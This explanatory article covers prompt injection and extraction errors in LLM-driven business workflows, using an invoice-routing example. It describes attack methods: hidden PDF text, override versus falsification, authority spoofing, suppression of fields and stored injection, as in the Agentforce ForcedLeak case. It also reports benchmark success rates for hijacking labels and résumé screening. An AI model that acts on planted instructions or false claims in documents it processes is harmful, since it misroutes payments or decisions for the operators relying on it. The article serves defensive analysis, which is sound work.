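# Prompt injection and extraction errors in language models that route business workflows

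## What does a language model do inside a business workflow?

A business workflow is a program that carries a piece of work, such as an invoice or a customer complaint, through fixed steps to an outcome, such as a payment or a ticket assigned to a technician. The Workflow Management Coalition, an industry standards body, defined the term in its glossary as "the automation of a business process, in whole or part", with documents and tasks passing between participants under procedural rules. These rules work on data in named fields, which letters, emails and scanned bills lack, so somebody had to read them and type in the values. Companies now use large language models (LLMs) for much of that reading. LLMs are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in response to text input.

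Using a language model adds ways for work to go wrong that older workflows did not have. Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make it do something its operator did not ask for, such as an instruction in an invoice to approve it. An extraction error is a field value that does not match the document, such as 1,840 where the invoice shows 18,400, and it can occur without an attacker. Either can send work down the wrong branch while the model's output looks normal to the program that receives it.

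The security foundation OWASP (2026) includes both prompt injection and extraction errors in its latest list of the ten main risks of LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, though it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. Credible but wrong output that influences an automated workflow falls under "misinformation", which ranks seventh but is near the top by incident count. The ranking is therefore a weak guide to which problem a particular company will encounter first.

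### The workflow as a graph

Builders usually draw a workflow as a graph, with boxes for the operations and arrows for their order. A trigger, such as an arriving email, starts the run. Steps then fetch, convert or reshape data. At a branch, the program makes a routing decision by picking one of several outgoing arrows. Actions change something outside the workflow, for instance by sending a message, writing to a database or releasing a payment.

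An LLM component is one box in this graph. Ordinary code assembles its input and passes its output to the next box. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Predefined paths limit what can go wrong. The model can choose the wrong branch, but it cannot add one, so its output cannot delete a supplier record if no box in the graph does that.

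The input to the model normally has two parts. The operator sets out the task in the system message, and the document to be processed comes in a separate message. In the examples in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the system message holds a one-line instruction to extract event details, and the user's message holds the text about the event. The model processes both messages as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or a piece of one, and it writes its answer one token at a time. Text in a document can act as an instruction because the document and the instructions reach the model in the same sequence.

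### Extracting, labelling and writing

Inside a workflow the model mostly does one of three jobs.

The first is extraction, which turns free text or a scanned document into named fields. On n8n, an open-source platform where users assemble workflows in a visual editor, they can do this with the *Information Extractor*. The user gives it text and describes the fields in words, through an example or with a formal schema. The extractor in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) works similarly. Its model receives the parsed text of an invoice, with instructions to return only the requested fields and to leave a field empty when the invoice lacks it.

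Choosing a label is the second job. The builder supplies a closed list of categories and the model assigns each item to one of them. Anthropic's guide gives the example of customer service, where general questions, refund requests and technical problems each go on to a different process. IBM's Concert Workflows platform opens in this way too: as Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, describe it, a first model sorts each request by intent, and one of the available labels is "reject". (Anthropic and others also use the word "routing" for sending easy questions to cheaper models. That is a separate subject.)

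The third job is writing text that a later step will use, such as a reply to a customer or a summary for an approver. A single workflow can combine these jobs. One public n8n template checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes and has a model sort new messages into categories such as high priority, inquiry and billing. A model then writes a reply suited to the category. For billing messages, the reply confirms the amount, due date and invoice number. The workflow saves each reply as a draft, which a person has to send.

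The effect of a mistake on routing depends on what the model produces. A wrong label changes the route immediately. A wrong field changes it only if a later rule uses that field. Otherwise, the error stays in the database until somebody relies on it. A misleading summary changes the route by influencing the decision of the person who reads it.

### The invoice example

Suppose a company receives an invoice for 18,400 euros by email. The supplier, the invented Noordvliet Pumps BV, has attached it as a PDF. The company's payment rule is simple. It pays known suppliers automatically when the sum is below 5,000 euros, and a manager must approve anything larger. The workflow runs as follows:

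1. The arrival of the email triggers the workflow, and code pulls the text out of the PDF.
2. Code calls the model. The system message asks for the supplier, the amount, the order number and a route, and explains the four routes: pay, manager, review and reject. The text of the invoice follows as a separate message.
3. The model returns its answer as a JSON object. JSON is a plain-text format for named values that nearly all business software can read.
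4. Code checks the form of the object.
5. The workflow takes one of the four branches. "Pay" releases the money, "manager" asks a manager for approval, "review" puts the invoice in a clerk's queue and "reject" returns it to the sender.

If all goes well, step 3 produces this:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Noordvliet Pumps BV",
  "amount": 18400,
  "order_number": "PO-7731",
  "route": "manager"
}
```

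The check in step 4 needs a schema, a formal description of the fields an output must have, with their types and allowed values. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, which Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, are preparing as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. For the invoice, the schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
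    "supplier":     { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "amount":       { "type": ["number", "null"] },
    "order_number": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "route": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["pay", "manager", "review", "reject"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "amount", "order_number", "route"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A "string" is any run of characters, and "enum" lists the only permitted values. The last two lines require all four fields and forbid any others. OpenAI's feature requires both settings. It also lets builders allow "null", the JSON value for "nothing here", to mark a missing value. If an invoice has no order number, a schema that required a string would leave the model no accurate way to fill the field.

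A validator, the program that applies the schema, would accept the object above, and would also accept it with "pay" in the last field or with an amount of 12. All three are what Dusseault and colleagues call instances of the schema, meaning documents that satisfy its rules. Those rules contain nothing about what the PDF shows.

### Who picks the branch

Step 5 leaves open how the workflow arrives at its branch. There are two basic ways to build it, and they fail differently.

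In one design, the model chooses the route. The system message contains the payment rule, the model applies it and writes "manager", and the program uses that word to select the next step. n8n's *Text Classifier* does this in a single node. The builder enters a name and a description for each category, the model picks a category, and n8n sends the item down the matching branch.

In the other build, code computes the route, so anything the model writes under "route" has no effect. The model provides the supplier and the amount, and the program looks up the supplier in the company's file and compares the amount with 5,000. On n8n, the comparison would go in a *Switch*, a box in which the builder writes a rule for each exit, such as "amount is greater than or equal to 5,000".

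In the first build, changing one word in the model's output, the route, is enough to get the 18,400-euro invoice past the manager. An object that gives 18,400 as the amount and "pay" as the route contradicts company policy, but a program that looks only at the route will release the money. In the second build that word has no effect, and no sentence in the invoice can change the 5,000-euro limit, because the limit is in code that the model can't modify. The code still relies on values from the model, though, and those can be wrong. Many European firms would print the sum as 18.400,00, with a point marking the thousands. If the model returns 18.4, the code applies the rule correctly and sends the invoice to automatic payment. The company then pays Noordvliet 18 euros and 40 cents without the manager's knowledge.

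When a program computes the route from facts the model extracts, the model can no longer misapply the rule, but it can still misstate the facts. If the program pays the same amount that it tested, a false total low enough to avoid the manager's review also reduces the payment. A dishonest supplier would therefore do better to target the supplier field or split the bill than to understate the total. The company lacks this protection if the model names the route itself, because the model can answer "pay" and the full 18,400 euros can go out.

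Code is probably the better choice for payment limits, but many routing decisions can't be reduced to a comparison. Deciding whether an email is a complaint or a question, or whether an attachment is an invoice, requires reading it. Builders can combine the two approaches. In the invoice example, the model could use the document to decide whether to choose "review" or "reject", and code could choose between "pay" and "manager" for the remaining invoices. One public n8n template for tracking invoices relies more on code, comparing the model's fields with existing records before a switch picks the branch.

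By default, n8n's Text Classifier discards an item that fits no category, and its Switch ignores an item that matches no rule. Builders can easily overlook this, and they have to turn on an extra output to catch these items. Otherwise, an invoice can drop out of the workflow, and the business may not notice until the supplier sends a reminder.

### Evidence from 6,003 public workflows

The largest body of evidence on how people wire models into workflows comes from *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026). Tang, Zhou and Chen collected workflows from n8n's public template library, kept those with at least one LLM component and some working logic, and removed duplicates, which left 6,003. n8n stores each workflow as a JSON file that records the boxes, their settings and the connections between them. They analysed these files as graphs without running the workflows, a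 method known as static analysis.

Another language model first labeled the main task of each workflow, and its labels matched human labels in 192 of 200 hand-checked cases. Writing text was the most common task, at 31.12% of workflows, followed by extraction (18.34%), planning and multi-step agent work (16.64%), and classification (9.68%). Extraction and classification, the two tasks that feed a routing decision most directly, together make up 28%. Each workflow received only one label, so the share that extracts or classifies at some step is presumably higher.

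The study also looked at the boxes immediately before and after each LLM step. The most common arrangement, found in 27.11% of these contexts, was a logic step on both sides. The study's "logic" category includes the IF and Switch boxes that choose branches, but also boxes that merge data, rename fields or simply wait. The figure supports the view of the model as a middle component whose output other code consumes, but it does not establish that more than a quarter of models sit next to a routing decision.

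To find out what a wrong output could affect, the researchers followed each workflow forward from every LLM step, up to six connections, looking for a step that acts on an outside service. They then sorted the workflows by what came between those two steps.

| What lies between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, parsing or validation steps | 2,509 | 41.80% |
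| No detected control step | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A detected human gate | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable LLM step | 372 | 6.20% |

Excluding the last two rows, 4,268 workflows had a path from the model to an outside action, and about 4% of those had a detected human gate.

Each workflow received one label, even if it had several paths. A human gate on any path put the workflow in the human row, even if another path ran straight to an action. By the same rule, some workflows in the first row also contain a direct path, so 26.52% understates how common direct paths are. The first row is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a step that only strips stray formatting from the model's answer counts the same as one that compares an amount with a limit.

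The count of human gates could be too low, because Tang and colleagues accepted only explicit signs, such as an approval box or the phrase "wait for approval". A person who reads saved drafts before sending them, as in the Gmail template, leaves no such sign in the file. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that their detector captured the paths correctly, but they give no error rate.

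A larger limitation is that the sample contains only published templates, many of them tutorials or demonstrations, while most production workflows are private. A finance department that adapts an invoice template may add an approval step that the tutorial left out. The files also don't show how often a branch runs or what the models return. The 2.78% therefore describes how people design and share workflows, not the proportion of real payments that a human approves.

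Of the 6,003 workflows whose design the study examined, 1,829 had some built-in error handling, and the researchers could trace it to a model's output in 684 of those. Most of it consisted of settings that retry a failed step or let the workflow continue after an error. These settings respond when a step fails or returns nothing, so they would not catch the invoice amount of 18.4, which is in a correctly formed object.

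## How can text in an incoming document change where the work is sent?

An invoice can change where it is sent because the supplier's text reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the company's instructions. Developers train models to give some parts of that sequence priority over others, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in an invoice but does not rule out the possibility.

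### One sequence for instructions and data

In the invoice example, the operator's instructions and the invoice are in separate messages, but some real prompts combine them. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that puts the task instructions, the text of the supplier's invoice and the list of fields to return in one message.

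Chat models mark each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and vendors rank these roles by authority. According to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the vendors' rankings place a developer's instructions above an end user's messages and give no authority to uploaded files, retrieved documents or text quoted inside a user's message. A model should therefore treat an invoice as information, not as instructions. However, a workflow that sends the invoice as the user's message, as the example does, gives an outsider's text the user role, whose instructions models normally follow. The model then has to work out that the invoice is only material to process.

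Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why this is difficult. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion for every token. The word "pay" gets the same numbers whether the operator or the supplier wrote it, and no permanent tag records the author. Markers around the document don't supply such a tag, because they are themselves tokens that an attacker can imitate. The model then combines information from across the sequence through an operation called attention, which is a weighted sum. Pant and colleagues split that sum in two:

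```
updated state = (weighted sum over the operator's tokens)
              + (weighted sum over the document's tokens)
```

Training can reduce the influence of the second part. It can't remove it, since the supplier and the amount have to come from there.

Pant and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurately any method could identify who wrote a piece of text from the model's internal numbers. With equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of text differ inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so the error is zero only if they never overlap. Single words are certain to overlap because operators and suppliers use the same vocabulary. For the model's later states, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Their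 theorem rules out a guarantee under stated assumptions but does not estimate how often attacks work. It does not cover systems in which separate code makes the decision.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how language models internally represent roles such as "user" and "tool". They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put users' words from 200 real conversations inside the marker for tool output, which a model should read but never obey. In four models, the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of 76–88%, and "tool" never got more than 20%. This shows that the models internally represented text that read like a user's request as coming from the user,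 despite its marker. Agents carried out planted commands more often when their internal activity more strongly identified those commands as the user's.

The four models were moderate in size, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better. Role markers do affect behaviour somewhat. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same rules for handling untrusted text either in the system message or after the question, and the rules worked far better in the system message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, which seems about right.

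### The comparison with SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text that contained a conflicting instruction, and the model followed that instruction. The software developer Simon Willison saw a security problem for every program that pastes a stranger's text into a prompt. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

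SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's entry into the middle of a command, and an entry that itself contains SQL can then become part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries:

```sql
SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

In a parameterised SQL query, the program sends the command and the supplier's name separately, and the database uses the name only as a value to look up, so no name can become a command. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible,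 given how language models were designed at the time.

In Goodside's examples, the person who typed the text was also using the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this form, the attacker has no access to the application but leaves text where the application will later read it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Indirect injection is the main concern for a workflow that processes incoming mail, where an attacker can deliver the text by sending an email.

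In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the centre, calls the comparison between the two dangerous. He points out that a database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Security teams that treat prompt injection like SQL injection may wait for a complete fix, or believe a vendor who offers one, but David C thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist.

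*Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a 2025 paper by database researchers, also describes prompt injection as harder to address than SQL injection. Its preferred policy is to keep unsanitised data out of the prompt. An invoice workflow can hardly comply, because it calls the model to read the supplier's own words. A program cannot reliably sanitise those words either, because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

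David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. Noordvliet can't release money from the company's account, but the workflow can, and it reads Noordvliet's invoice. The model has no access to the bank, but it still acts as a deputy because the program releases money based on its answer. Developers can repair a confused deputy in ordinary software. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers can't rule out deception, so they have to reduce its likelihood and impact.

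For workflows, the confused deputy is a more useful comparison than SQL injection. It focuses on what the program will do with the model's answer, which the builder controls, rather than on the sender's wording of the input.

### Where the text can hide

In an unattended workflow, an attacker may not need to hide the instructions and can write them in the remarks line of an invoice if nobody looks at the page. Hiding them becomes useful when a person may also open the document, as the manager does with any invoice above the limit.

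*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on detecting hidden instructions, lists many ways of hiding text in PDFs and web pages. They include white letters on a white background, tiny type, text behind an image or beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that display different characters from the ones stored in the file. The words remain in the file, so software that extracts its text can pass the model words that the manager doesn't see. Murray found such text in real CVs, research papers and theses. Almost all of the CVs with hidden text contained instructions to recommend the candidate or something similar.

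The software that opens a file determines which hidden words reach the model. Murray reports that a common PDF converter ignores text in a layer the author has switched off, while ChatGPT can still read it. A company that inspects one converter's output therefore can't assume that another tool, or a model given the PDF directly, gets the same text. Workflows that give scanned pages to a model as images have a similar problem, since Greshake and colleagues showed that images can also carry instructions.

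The sender also controls the metadata attached to a document, such as the title and author stored in a PDF, the file name and the subject line of the email. Metadata reaches the model only if the builder's code includes it in the prompt, perhaps to help identify the supplier. People who check the visible page would probably never look at the metadata.

Anyone who can find a web form can type into a box labelled "description" or "company name", and the database stores the text as the value of a named field. The text may then look like the company's own data, although a stranger wrote it.

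Some applications search a large collection and show the model only the best matches, which can accidentally keep out an attacker's document. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 collections and found that ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text unless its author had optimised it for the search. An invoice workflow lacks this protection because it reads every document that arrives.

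### Four paths to the wrong branch

In workflows where the model chooses the route, the most direct way is for the text to change the model's answer in the route field. Text in Noordvliet's invoice leads the model to answer "pay" instead of "manager", while every other field stays correct. Yao and colleagues call such a changed answer a hijack. In one of their tests, text planted in a sports article made a model classify the article as world news. The program that receives the answer can't detect the change, because "world" is one of the labels it allows, just as "pay" is one of the four permitted routes.

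If code computes the route, an attacker can change it only by changing a fact that the code reads. Suppose a sender unknown to the company submits a bill for 4,900 euros. The code should find no match in the supplier file and send the bill to review. But text in the document could lead the model to return "Noordvliet Pumps BV" as the supplier. The code then finds a known supplier and a sum below 5,000 euros, so it chooses "pay", as its rule requires. The unknown sender gets the money if the program takes the account number from the bill, but Noordvliet gets it if the program uses the account in the supplier file.

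Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested this kind of change on invented industrial documents. In one task, a model turned suppliers' quotes into JSON records for a purchasing department. One quote was for $11,040 and contained planted text meant to change the price to one cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet kept the real price and reported the attempt in a field for compliance problems. If it had recorded the false price, any rule that picks the cheapest offer would have picked that quote.

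A third way to change where the work is sent is to remove the reason for a review. Suppose the company adds a yes/no field to its schema for changed bank details and sends every "yes" to a clerk. An attacker can then try to avoid review by making the model answer "no" or leave the field empty. Watson and colleagues call the omission of required information "suppression". Its success varied more between tasks than that of the other attacks they tried, and they suggest that missing information may be more noticeable in some tasks than in others. An empty field avoids review if the rule is "review if the answer is yes", but not if the rule is "skip the review only if the answer is no". Neither rule catches a false "no".

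The fourth path affects a later decision rather than the first routing decision. For example, the schema might also have a free-text field for delivery notes. The model copies the supplier's note accurately, the invoice correctly goes to the manager, and the database stores the note. A month later, another model reads the stored notes to decide which open invoices the company should pay first. The supplier wrote the note for this second model, which receives it from the company's own database, a source the builder of the second workflow may well consider safe. The note reaches the second model because the first model extracted it accurately.

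Researchers at the security firm Noma demonstrated such a delayed attack in 2025 on Agentforce, a system of AI agents from the business software company Salesforce. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* reports that they entered text in the description field of a public web form, which accepted 42,000 characters. The text went into the customer database and took effect when an employee asked the AI about that sales contact. According to The Hacker News (2025), the aim was to leak sensitive data. The demonstration confirms that stored text can influence a model that reads it later, but not that anyone has used it to redirect work.

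*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that stored text does nothing until a later run loads it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes instructions that lie dormant in documents, emails and calendar invitations until an application retrieves them. Some systems load certain records every time, and others only when a search or a file request calls for them. So a notes field that goes into every payment summary is riskier than one that staff open now and then. Builders can reduce this risk by passing only numbers and fixed labels from one model to the next.

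### Override and falsification

Planted text can work in two ways. An override is an instruction to abandon part of the task and do something else, such as ignoring the payment rule. A falsification leaves the task unchanged but supplies a false fact for the model to report. Watson and colleagues tried both on six kinds of industrial document, and falsification was more successful on all six. Claude Sonnet resisted every override but accepted many falsifications.

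The likely reason is that a falsification resembles what business documents normally contain. The operator has told the model to apply the payment rule, so a model can learn to detect that an instruction in the invoice to ignore the rule conflicts with the operator's. But suppliers really do write that an earlier total was wrong, that an invoice replaces a previous one, or that a colleague has already agreed to a price. An extractor that disregarded all such statements would perform badly. Watson and colleagues similarly explain that their falsifications described a piece of information as incorrect and in need of changing, and that users also legitimately ask for such changes.

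Either technique can be used in any of the four paths. The plainest text in Yao and colleagues' tests falsely stated that staff had already verified the attacker's label. It didn't order the model to change its answer, but it was often enough to change the route. The researchers presented the statement as a system notice, which also gave it some authority, so the two techniques are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

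OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than simple overrides. Detecting such an attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the necessary context.

The theorem of Pant and colleagues also does not cover falsification. They prove it is impossible to guarantee that routing and similar decisions depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text, and not on irrelevant details of how it is encoded. A false statement changes the meaning, so even a model whose decisions depended only on meaning could accurately report the false statement and therefore send an invoice to the wrong branch.

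### A document that lies in plain view

Suppose Noordvliet bills the company for pumps it never delivered. The invoice contains no hidden text and nothing addressed to a machine. The model extracts every field correctly, and the company pays. Most people would call this invoice fraud, and a clerk could have fallen for it too.

Common definitions of prompt injection agree that it involves instructions. Damianakis and Psounis require the model to treat the attacker's text as an instruction with high authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also refers to malicious instructions from a third party, though it classes prompt injection as a whole as social engineering. In August 2026 Willison accepted a reader's objection that an attack on a coding agent was not classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website.

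Statements about authority are hard to classify. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval makes a claim rather than giving an instruction, and whether the system should act on it depends on whether the approval took place. If the system ignores all such claims, it also ignores the true ones, and employees with genuine approvals don't get their refunds.

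They generalise this with contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions that permit it. In their view, many attacks falsify one of these, for example by forging the sender or inventing an approval, to make an inappropriate action look appropriate. They argue informally that no fixed policy can block all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests.

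That argument holds only if the model cannot check the claim when it decides. This is true of a model that sees only the email, but a company can ask the department head or look up the approval in its own system. The limit therefore applies to decisions based on the document alone.

An invented approval sends the refund down the same branch whether the company calls it injection or fraud, but the distinction matters for choosing a defence. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents may stop it from obeying an instruction to answer "pay", but does nothing about an invoice for pumps that never arrived, because that invoice contains no instruction. To catch it, the company needs a delivery record, as it did when clerks read the invoices.

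## How often do such attacks succeed, and who has tried them?

Researchers measure how well planted text works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Published rates range from below 1% to 100%, depending largely on the model and the wording of the text. Attempts outside the laboratory are easy to find, but confirmed harm is rare.

### Industrial documents

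Watson and colleagues at Purdue University ran the test that most resembles an invoice workflow. Their six tasks cover suppliers' quotes, product data, chemical hazards, maintenance, quality inspections and customs, and each produces a structured record. They planted five types of text: override, falsification, suppression, schema breaking (requesting a different output format) and exfiltration (trying to make the model reveal information it should withhold).

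Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials on five models, or 65.1%. The rate was 57.0% when the injected text was inside the source document and 73.2% when the researchers added it to the end of the prompt. The lower figure fits the invoice example better, because Noordvliet controls the invoice but not the rest of the prompt. Watson and colleagues suggest that text at the end may have more influence because it is closest to the model's answer. If they are right, a supplier could gain some of that advantage by putting the text in the last line of the invoice, since the example workflow puts the document last.

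The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and attacks on these succeeded 84–90% of the time. The rate was 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The average for just those two is about 33%.

The success rate also depends on the type of injected text. Falsification succeeded in 100% of trials on GPT-4o and 45% on Claude Sonnet, while override succeeded in 30% and 0%. If code picks the branch, Claude's 45% falsification rate matters more than its overall rate of 10.7%, because an attacker can mislead that code only through a false or missing fact. Schema breaking matters less for routing, since a validator should reject an output in the wrong format.

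These rates are only a rough guide. The documents were synthetic, and GPT-4o and the three small models are old by the standards of late 2026. Watson and colleagues also call the Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in their list of models but "Claude Sonnet 5" in their results, so it is unclear which version resisted the attacks so well. They did not check whether the models' records were correct when there was no attack.

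Their way of counting successes may be the biggest weakness. A program searched each output for marker text that would appear if the attack had worked, but a model can repeat that text while rejecting the attack. Claude Sonnet's warning about the one-cent price quoted the price, so a search for it could count the record as a success. In another case, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but disclosed the number in its warning.

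### Changing a label

When a model routes work by outputting a label, an attacker only has to change that label. Yao and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed, using news articles with four possible topics and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They tested three LLMs and two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted option.

For each article, they picked a wrong label at random as the target. They excluded articles that the model gave the target label even without planted text. Among the rest, they counted a hijack whenever the model returned the target label. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from inflating the hijack rate.

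Their "plain note" is the false notice that editors have verified the article's category. A second version adds a claim that the label is certain and a request that the model give it full probability. In a separate test, they tried fifteen texts on each of 200 articles. The table gives the results for news, with no defence in place.

| System | Plain note, 200 articles | Plain note, 400 articles | Note claiming certainty, 400 articles | Articles that at least one of 15 texts hijacked |
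|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (LLM) | 60% | 65% | 100% | 174 of 200 |
| Kimi-K3 (LLM) | 26% | 31% | 100% | 157 of 200 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (LLM) | 23% | 30% | 100% | 165 of 200 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 1% | 75% | 168 of 200 |
| Jev 1.14 | 7% | 10% | 16% | 34 of 200 |

Adding one sentence raised the attack's success rate on Kimi-K3 from 31% to 100%. The plain note almost never worked on Microsoft's decision model, but at least one of the fifteen texts worked on 84% of the articles. A company that tests its workflow with only one planted sentence could therefore badly underestimate its risk, especially if outsiders can submit documents repeatedly.

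It is less clear how well these rates would apply to payments. The note's claim is plausible because editors do assign categories to articles, and a model might be less likely to accept a claim in an invoice that the invoice has been approved. The undefended prompt also contained no warning about untrusted text. Explicit rules in the system message prevented most hijacks by the stronger note, but checks on the model's confidence mostly failed to catch them.

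### Screening résumés

Hiring is a useful test case because the routing decision is simple and the applicant writes the whole document. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would judge a candidate qualified, given a job description and one of 100 synthetic résumés. An attack counted as successful if the model answered "qualified". Résumés without planted text show how often the model gives that answer when there is no attack.

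Some of their attacks told the model to ignore its previous instructions. In another, which they call authority spoofing, the attacker poses as someone the model should trust, such as the hiring manager.

| Model | No planted text | "Ignore" instruction | Authority spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 15% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 27% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 100% | 100% |

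With 100 résumés per cell, sampling error can reach about ten percentage points, but the gap between the two attacks on the GPT models is far larger. The gap fits what Watson and colleagues found for falsification, although authority spoofing is not pure falsification because it typically combines a claim that someone has already made the decision with an instruction to follow it.

Liu and colleagues also tested two newer models and reported their average results across résumé screening, paper review, code review and email summaries. Authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on the small Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without an attack. The exact values should be treated with some caution, because the paper gives both 70% and 97% for what appears to be the same attack on email summaries by Llama-3.1-8B with no defense in place.

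### Frontier models

Newer models from the leading laboratories can do much better. The most current figures come from *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor. The company took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and planted attacks modelled on ones its own researchers had discovered. The models worked as agents on long tasks, and the attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

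| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The average attack success rate across the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that upgrading often helps, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Kimi K3. A company would therefore have to test each new release rather than assume it is safer.

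PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and it advertises the benchmark's high success rates against frontier models. Those rates probably reflect a capable attacker rather than a typical one. But they could be too low for routing. A model that refuses to install ransomware may still copy a false total from an invoice, because copying totals is its job. Success rates for the same model can vary widely by task. Attacks on Kimi-K3 succeeded 31.4% of the time in this benchmark, while the note that claimed certainty succeeded against it on every eligible news article.

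Even a low success rate can be a problem if the sender can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist it again, and repeated odd invoices may attract attention. But an attacker can vary the wording, and in an unattended workflow there may be nobody to notice the invoices.

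### Hidden text in real résumés

The laboratory tests measure what happens after someone plants text. Some of the best data on how often people do so comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Its detector first looked for text that a reader could not see. A language model then judged whether someone had hidden the text to influence the screening.

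The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. The true count could be higher or lower, although Zhang and colleagues call this figure a lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. They also inspected 100 résumés that had passed two detectors and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out that the detectors missed another 1% or 2%.

Most of the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. Instructions such as "Hire Me" appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the more recent of two datasets and 4.3% of those in the other, which goes back to 2019. In total, about 140 résumés contained instructions, or one in 1,400 of all résumés in the two datasets. Nearly all the CVs that Murray found contained instructions, so they may not be typical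 of job applications with hidden text.

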